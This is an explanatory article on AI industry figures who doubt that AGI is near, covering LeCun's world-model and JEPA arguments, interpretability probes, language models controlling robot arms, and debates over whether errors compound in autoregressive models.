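# AI industry insiders who doubt that AGI is near

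## Who are the industry's skeptics, and what exactly do they doubt?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though definitions vary. Leaders of the largest AI companies have predicted for several years that it will arrive soon. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Roytburg reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025). A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Short timelines extend up to about five years from the date of the forecast, and long ones extend ten years or more.

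Several prominent people in the industry reject the short timelines. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on learning by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then started the company Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla. François Chollet designed a well-known test of machine reasoning while at Google, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two chief executives, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, have also voiced doubts.

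All of them count as insiders because they work, or recently worked, at a company that builds or sells advanced AI. The label fits Sutton loosely, since he is chiefly a professor at the University of Alberta but also works at Keen Technologies, a small company trying to build AGI. Doubt is much more common in universities. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that the split may arise because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. That would explain doubt among professors better than doubt from someone who helped build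 OpenAI.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Meta's Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Karpathy replied that so much compression leaves the model with only a "hazy recollection" of its training text, but that the model also learns general ways of solving problems. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement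 learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones, such as a program that passed its tests, more likely.

Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result as text before writing the next command. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the task is done or the agent stops. The instructions and results sit in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once. Karpathy compares it to working memory, because a model answers questions about a book much better with the chapter in the window than from its weights alone. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. A system with continual learning would keep changing the model itself during use, not only its notes or the text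 in its context window.

Researchers score models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They also estimate an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

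### Three different doubts

People called skeptics may doubt the route to AGI, the pace of progress, or the usefulness of the term "AGI" itself. These doubts are largely independent, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

Skeptics of the current route to AGI claim that language models, however large, will not get there without a different kind of system. LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025, while still at Meta, that the field would not get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Barfield reported. He thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, especially as a result of the system's own actions. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that a machine with a world model can imagine an action, predict the state of the world that would follow, and plan accordingly (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun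 discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn from what happens after it acts. Sutskever suspects that people have some principle of learning that present models lack. Chollet thinks the models fall short in handling unfamiliar problems, and Wolf thinks they fall short in asking original questions.

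In an episode of the podcast *Decoder* released on December 1, 2025, IBM CEO Arvind Krishna gave odds of "zero to 1%" that the current set of known technologies will reach AGI, according to the transcript in Metacast's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna says there is no AI bubble after all*. He thought AGI might require fusing language models with the hard knowledge that people have spent thousands of years discovering, and even then he was only "a maybe". He had just estimated that the data centers announced in pursuit of AGI, about 100 gigawatts in total, would cost $8 trillion, and that their owners would need roughly $800 billion of profit to cover the interest. Still, he thought the same technology would unlock trillions of dollars of productivity, as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will*.

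The interest bill can be calculated, but Krishna's 1% is a hunch. He showed no working for it, did not define AGI and gave no date. The estimate covers only technologies known in late 2025, so a laboratory could discover a new one in 2027 and build AGI with it the year after without contradicting him. Krishna said he suspected that something beyond language models exists, and that nobody in 2016 could have predicted today's language models.

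Karpathy accepted that today's methods can lead to AGI but thought they would take much longer than company leaders suggest. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would take about a decade to make agents work. He set a high standard for these agents, which should be "almost like an employee or an intern" whom one would hire. He said that agents at the time were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well, and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult, and said that his estimate came from intuition after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He later added on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", as Roytburg reported.

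The definition of an agent matters a good deal here. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he came across the interview, then noticed that Karpathy meant something else by the word. Both can be right, since programs can now write useful code under supervision but are still some way from being colleagues.

Commentators quickly conflated Karpathy's doubt with Sutton's. Roytburg quoted John Coogan, a podcast host, who wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash" from hearing the two men within weeks of each other. But Karpathy had disagreed with Sutton in his interview. Sutton thinks a system that learns by imitating people and has no goal of its own is "starting in the wrong place". Karpathy described an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse by trial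 and error. The agent found rewards too rarely to learn anything. He concluded that "you have to get the language model first" and then build the agent on top. If language models could do office work competently in 2028, Karpathy would have been wrong about the speed of progress, and Sutton about the more basic question of whether imitation is the right starting point.

Nadella objected to the concept of AGI. In a February 2025 interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella*, he said that a company declaring it had reached AGI would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. Patel asked whether AI would ever automate everything a person can do on a computer. Nadella answered that cognitive labor is not a fixed quantity. If an agent sorts his email, he moves on to reviewing the three drafts that matter, and once AI can do that too, he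 will have another task.

This is an argument about what to measure, and it is compatible with very fast progress. One drawback of measuring growth is that an AI could do most office work years before the growth figures reflected it. Nadella half conceded this in the same interview when he said that the hard part of deployment is changing how organizations work.

Nadella's language has since changed. In November 2026 he defended the word "superintelligence" as a description of AI, according to Quasim's *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (2026). Later that month he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes The Verge, reports that he qualified this by saying he meant it with respect to the economy. That condition is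 close to the test he had set in 2025.

Sutskever questions the usual concept of AGI as well as the current route to it. He told Patel in November 2025 that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and that it overshot. He argued that a human is not an AGI by the usual definition, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning on the job instead. He expects something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

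### Who said what, and when

| Person | Employer at the time | Statement | Timeline given | Doubt | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta | Feb. 2025: scaling up LLMs will not reach human-level AI | None | Route | April 2026, at AMI Labs: at best "on a good path" within five years |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; Keen Technologies | Sept. 2025: LLMs imitate people and have no goals | None | Route | – |
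| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Nov. 2025: current approaches will stall short of a humanlike learner | 5 to 20 years | Route, partly concept | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs (education startup) | Oct. 2025: agents fall far short of a hired worker | About 10 years | Pace | Much more favorable about coding agents |
| François Chollet | Google | June 2024: LLMs are an off-ramp on the way to AGI | About 10 years | Route | 2025, at his startup Ndea: about 5 years |
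| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | March 2025: current training yields obedient students, not original scientists | None | Route | – |
| Arvind Krishna | IBM | Dec. 2025: 0–1% chance that known technologies reach AGI | None | Route | – |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Feb. 2025: AGI milestones mean little; watch economic growth | None | Concept | Nov. 2026: "AGI-pilled" about the economy |

Five of these eight people gave no date in the statements in the table, and LeCun has since given only an earliest date. Brown University quoted him as saying that within five years "at the very best" researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. This implies that human-level AI won't arrive before about 2031.

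Some of the skeptics who give dates don't put AGI very far off. Sutskever's range runs from late 2030 to late 2045, so its near end is close to Altman's 2030. Chollet's revised estimate is about the same. Karpathy's estimate of a decade, which points to 2035, is the only long timeline in the table that its author has not explicitly shortened, though his tone has changed.

The optimists have meanwhile become more specific. *The Free Press Journal* reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The latest date in Hassabis's forecast is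 autumn 2029, about a year before the earliest date in Sutskever's.

Sutskever and Hassabis, then, could turn out to nearly agree on when AGI will arrive. They differ on whether the big companies' current approach will produce it. Sutskever told Patel that he expects those companies to all stall at about the same point, and that they could still make "stupendous revenue" there. Strong sales would therefore be consistent with his view, but a language model that learned a new job as quickly as a person does would prove him wrong.

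## Do language models lack a model of the world?

LeCun set out his case in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, in a position paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The abstract opens with the question of how machines could learn "as efficiently as humans and animals" (reproduced in Benzon, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*). LeCun proposed a machine with a world model that predicts the outcomes of actions, a module that scores those outcomes, and a module that searches for the actions with the best score. He gave the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice because anyone that age knows enough about moving objects to foresee what happens when a car takes a bend too fast. He argued that a system without that knowledge has to run off the road many times to learn the same thing.

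In 2026 he has applied the argument to language models. In his April lecture, Brown University reported, he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He added that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "completely incapable" of such prediction. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is more or less the same as reasoning. Because of that exception, AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures do not contradict him, though a language model that coped with unfamiliar objects in a real room would.

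The term "world model" is loose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has complained that it has become a label for every shortcoming of present AI, according to an article in Chinese by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. Mitchell also pointed out that nobody knows how much of the world such a model would have to cover, or whether it would produce general intelligence.

### The comparison with a four-year-old

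LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world, and he supports this by comparing the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a child sees. The largest language models train on about 30 trillion tokens. At roughly three bytes per token, that is 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or about 10¹⁴. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, each carrying about a byte per second, so the two eyes together deliver 2 megabytes a second, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes over those four years. "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs", he said at a conference in Paris in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He told Gamble that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text used to train such a model, which is about right for someone who reads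 eight hours a day.

The arithmetic is sound as a rough estimate, and it shows how little text the world has compared with video. YouTube's users upload 16,000 hours of video in about half an hour. A system that could learn from video as well as language models learn from text would have nearly unlimited training data.

But a byte from the eye carries less new information than a byte of text. When a child looks at a wall, the optic nerves send another 2 megabytes every second, even if nothing has changed. Text leaves out most of this repetition because people write down only what seems worth telling. Nobody knows how much smaller the child's total would be if it counted only new information, but the reduction could be by a very large factor. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason, plan and find their way around, so touch and hearing evidently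 supply enough information.

The comparison also leaves out the images, and often video, that the leading language models now train on. The limits of text alone are therefore a weaker objection to these models than to those of 2022.

Another difficulty is that large amounts of visual data are not sufficient, as LeCun's own research shows. He and his colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a video model, on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. Something else must matter too, such as the size of the model, the chance to handle things or, as LeCun would agree, the method of learning.

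### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which came out of his failed attempts to build systems that learn from video. He told Gamble that he had worked on the problem for over 15 years and had spent the first ten "essentially failing" because he was training systems to predict every pixel. He gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but nobody can predict in which direction, let alone the color of each pixel in the next frame. A system trained to predict every pixel wastes capacity on these unpredictable details.

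A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing or future part of the video instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the steps. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize what is there. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses the embeddings of what is hidden. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to provide the right answers. Training then reduces the difference

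‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m gives the positions of the hidden blocks, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the encoder's second copy. The calculation covers only the hidden blocks. No step reconstructs a pixel, so the encoder is free to drop whatever it cannot predict.

This freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same embedding, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to driving, describes collapse as all representations converging to a constant vector. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never training Ē directly. Instead, the weights of Ē slowly follow those of E as a moving average, which makes it harder for the two networks to collapse together. Several newer systems add a training penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out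 in all directions.

At this stage the model can fill in missing video but does not take actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the gripper's movements. This predictor is a world model in LeCun's sense because it takes the current embedding and a proposed movement and outputs the embedding of the next frame.

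The robot plans by searching. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and the encoder turns it into an embedding. The planner draws 800 random movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It draws new candidates near those and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement the planner found, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again.

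### What JEPA systems can do

Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations. These are the average success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
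| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, researchers also used Cosmos, a model that generates video, to plan the robot arm's movements. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and completed 80% of those tasks with the cup and 50% with the box. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting summaries works better than predicting pixels, at least for moving a robot arm.

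The system needed a lot of help, though. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, so they had already done the hardest part of the planning. The researchers also tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. And the model's predictions got worse the further ahead they went, a weakness similar to one LeCun sees in language models.

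The newest work, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), stacks several JEPAs on top of one another to plan further ahead. LeCun and others from AMI Labs are among its authors. Each level predicts further into the future than the one below and keeps less detail. The top level makes a coarse plan. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level beneath it, and so on down to the lowest level, which outputs movements. LeCun told Gamble that people plan a trip to Paris in much the same way, without starting from muscle commands. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, a single-level model succeeded 18% of the time and a three-level model 73%, with less computation. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. The three-level model did badly at a block-pushing task, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train it properly.

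One of their results fits poorly with the theory. When Zhang and colleagues moved from simulations to real videos, in which the room and lighting changed between clips, the model's performance fell to zero. The background was the easiest thing to predict within a clip, so the encoder kept it and discarded the robot. The team fixed this by also training the model to identify which action had led from one frame to the next. LeCun says that JEPA removes unpredictable details from the picture, but here the unpredictable detail was the robot arm, so a JEPA sometimes needs a second training task to keep the details that matter.

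With the fix, a second level improved the plans, but the team only measured how closely each planned path followed a human operator's. They said the next step was a test on a physical robot. Other researchers have tested a related model on a real robot arm. In *Traj-LeWM* (2026), an improved planner reached its target in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for the original. Each target was a position only 1.5 seconds away, and the paper describes the evidence as preliminary.

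According to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), AMI Labs had announced no product, model or benchmark result of its own by mid-November 2026, and its leaders did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years. The approach works on a small scale, and JEPA models have beaten some language models on narrow tests. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was better than PlausiVL, a system built on a language model, at predicting what a cook on video would do a second later. But FutureSearch also reported that no AMI Labs system had beaten a leading language model on a widely recognized benchmark.

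### Looking for a world model inside the network

LeCun infers that language models lack a world model from the way developers train them. Other researchers have looked for one inside the network.

In the best-known attempt, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to continue games with legal moves, choosing an illegal one about once in 10,000 predictions. It also did well on openings the team had left out of the training data, which memorization could not explain.

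The team then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% for a model with random weights. When the team altered the internal activity to represent a disc of the other color on one square, the model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. So the network had built a representation of the board from move lists alone and used it to choose moves.

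This refutes the strong claim that predicting the next token can never produce a model of whatever generated the tokens. But Othello is a tiny world, with 64 squares and nothing hidden, and the model was trained on millions of games. Results have been worse in messier settings. In a 2024 study, which 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers forced detours, which a driver with a real mental map of the city could have handled.

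Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why, and Newton's law of gravity then explained the orbits and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. If the network had learned Newton's law, the program would have found that law. Instead, it found a meaningless formula, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

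Vafa and colleagues also revisited Othello and found that models tended to confuse different boards when the same next moves were legal on both. This partly reconciles the two results. A network trained to predict the next step learns whatever helps with that prediction, which may be a representation of most of the board or only a set of shortcuts.

It is less clear that the orbit experiment supports LeCun's view. The network was small and trained only on orbits, whereas commercial language models are trained on text that explains Newton's law of gravitation and can apply it when asked. The network also predicted the next state of a physical system, which is roughly what LeCun wants machines to do. Its failure suggests that accurate prediction does not guarantee an understanding of causes, whether a system predicts words, positions or embeddings. JEPA's designers hope that discarding detail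 will help a model learn underlying regularities, but nobody has shown that a JEPA would pass the same test.

### Language models with robot arms

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., November 2026) is so far the strongest evidence against LeCun's view. The researchers, at Apple, connected general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to robot arms. Each model receives camera images, writes and runs code, commands the arm directly, and looks again after each step. The models had no demonstrations, no training on the tasks and no ready-made routines for grasping or placing.

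The team tested twelve tasks nine times each on a real robot arm. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials, while two models built specifically for controlling robots succeeded in 49 and 30. In one task, the robot had to cover each cube with a cup and then uncover the yellow one, which requires remembering something out of sight. The Apple system did this in all nine trials, and neither of the specialist models ever did.

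Some of the model's behavior looks a lot like predicting consequences. When the gripper could not grasp a book lying flat on the table, the model pushed the book partly over the table's edge. When a piece of fruit was too wide to grasp, the model pinned it against something heavier and slid the gripper underneath. It even detected that its cameras were miscalibrated, because the arm kept ending up away from where the commands should have sent it.

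The comparison slightly favored the Apple system, which was allowed to clear an error after a collision and continue, while a similar error ended the trial for the specialist models. But the gap was also wide in simulation, where Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on a benchmark of 120 tasks, compared with 49.2% and 42.9% for the best models of the two specialist types. None of the specialist models was a JEPA, so the study does not directly compare LeCun's method with language models.

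LeCun could reply that the system is slow and depends heavily on sight. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of thinking by the model, and Bagherieh and colleagues themselves say the approach is not yet practical. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, the success rate of Opus 5.5 in simulation fell from 82.8% to 36.8%. That drop supports LeCun's old point that words are a poor substitute for vision, but it gives little support to his conclusion about models that can process images.

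He could also say that the model is only doing geometry by writing code, not simulating the world. This may well be true, and nobody has examined the internals of Opus 5.5 to check. But this argument would weaken his position, because he has already conceded that language models are good at code. If a model can turn the handling of objects into a coding problem, that concession covers much more of the physical world than he intended.

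The trend also counts against his view. With the same setup, the older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of the simulated tasks, less than half the rate of Opus 5.5. Models have become much better at controlling robots in about a year, and Bagherieh and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied.

Language models and world models can be combined. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a model trained on language and images controls a robot with the help of a separate world model. After training on recordings of ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket, the world model could predict what a successful attempt would look like, even with a can of a color that was not in the recordings. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, has called world models and language models "complementary", according to FutureSearch. That is milder than LeCun's description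 of language models as a dead end.

### Where are the robot cats?

LeCun's most intuitive evidence is what machines still can't do. He said in Paris that language models can pass the bar exam, yet there are no domestic robots or "level-five" self-driving cars, and machines cannot do "even what a cat can do". Level five, the top of the industry's scale, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

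He is right about the household. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots could do in early 2026, found that most tasks involving handling or assembling objects were still confined to laboratories. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was positioning planks of a single type while a person drove the screws. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. The main obstacle was poor transfer. A robot trained on one lock or one shoe seldom showed that it could handle another. The exceptions were folding laundry and tidying up, which robots had done in unfamiliar homes.

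Robots do well where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes from trucks and containers and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%. But an employee has to bring a Stretch to the right place before it can start.

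The situation with cars is similar. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025. It operates only in areas it has prepared for, so its cars are level four. LeCun's statement is accurate, but someone who heard only that might not guess that driverless taxis are an ordinary sight in several American cities. His older point, that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, is stronger, because Waymo's cars needed millions of miles of practice.

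These shortcomings are weak evidence about language models in particular. Most of these cars and warehouse robots use systems built for a single job, so their narrowness is not a failure of text prediction. A robot may also fall short of a cat because of its body, since today's grippers have little sense of touch compared with a cat's paws. Machines that plan with world models are also far from matching a cat, so a large part of animal intelligence is still beyond every method. Whether AGI has to include that part depends on the definition. Hassabis's "full range of human cognitive abilities" might include an understanding of space and objects, but it does not obviously include folding a shirt.

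## Can language models plan, or do their errors pile up?

LeCun has another objection that would apply even to a model that understood the physical world. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token at a time and uses each token to help predict the next. An early error can therefore spoil the rest of the answer. LeCun (2024) concluded on a slide for a Harvard lecture in March that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed."

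The argument is simple algebra. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. The first token is fine with probability 1 − e. If the risks are independent, the first two are both fine with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e is 0.1%, or one fatal token in a thousand. An answer of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is correct 90.5% of the time. That falls to 36.8% at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000, at 10,000 tokens. Better training can make e smaller, but unless e reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

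LeCun was still showing the formula at New York University in September 2025, and described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He wants a redesigned system that searches for a good answer among abstract representations, much as a JEPA plans a robot's movements, before putting it into words.

### What the formula assumes

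*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is over whether it describes real systems. The argument assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to undo. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

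Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found evidence against the assumption that errors are independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, they gave three models about 200,000 prompts from eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. A formula that multiplies equal, independent risks of error fitted the results poorly. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then fell, but more gradually than an exponential would. They suggest that small imprecisions in how the network picks out the relevant earlier tokens add up until it produces a wrong token. So errors do accumulate, though not in the way LeCun's formula implies. Raju and Netrapalli's own formula failed completely on one of the eight tasks.

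The argument that errors pile up depends most on the assumption that mistakes are permanent, but reasoning models often correct their earlier mistakes. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long working before they answer. A wrong line stays in the text, but the final answer need not depend on it.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Keep the 0.1% chance that each token introduces a mistake, but suppose that while a mistake stands, each new token has a chance r of repairing it. If qₙ is the probability that the work is sound after n tokens, then

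qₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)qₙ + r(1 − qₙ)

This settles at r/(r + e), where repairs keep pace with new mistakes. With r at 1%, that is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%.

| Length in tokens | Correct with no repair | Correct with a 1% chance of repair per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 90.9% |

The table shows that the collapse comes from assuming that errors are permanent, and writing one token at a time does not by itself make them permanent. The 1% is only an illustration, however. A model will not repair a kind of mistake it never detects, and a correction cannot bring back a deleted file or a broken glass.

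### How far a small gain in accuracy goes

LeCun's formula also has a more cheerful reading, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They kept his assumptions and asked how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest task is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. These three models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. This is one way time horizons could grow quickly while scores on short tests barely move.

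Sinha and colleagues then measured how well models carry out a long task when there is nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But among the models that had to answer without writing out any working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn.

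Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant either. To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation got longer, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that a network trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. LeCun's formula is too optimistic in this respect, because one error makes the next more likely.

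The effect disappeared in reasoning models. When Qwen3 models worked through each turn before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it rewards a correct result over a plausible continuation. It may also be that the software removes the models' earlier reasoning from the context, so they start each turn afresh.

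The team also measured how many additions a model could do in one go and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

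Adding up numbers is much simpler than office work, because it involves no choice of action and the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents. These results are therefore compatible with Karpathy's complaint that agents are unreliable.

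### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, three months before that study, six researchers at Apple had published the best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can be made harder one notch at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
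- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded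 that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The first reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. The objection was correct, and the later version of Apple's paper leaves those puzzles out.

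Lawsen's other main objection, that the models hit their token limit before they could finish their answers, is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 disks. The models were already failing at eight disks, which need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models typically made their first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle after about 40 moves, an error that stopping early doesn't explain.

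Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Although he ran only a few trials, the results suggest that the models could express the method in code but had trouble carrying it out move by move.

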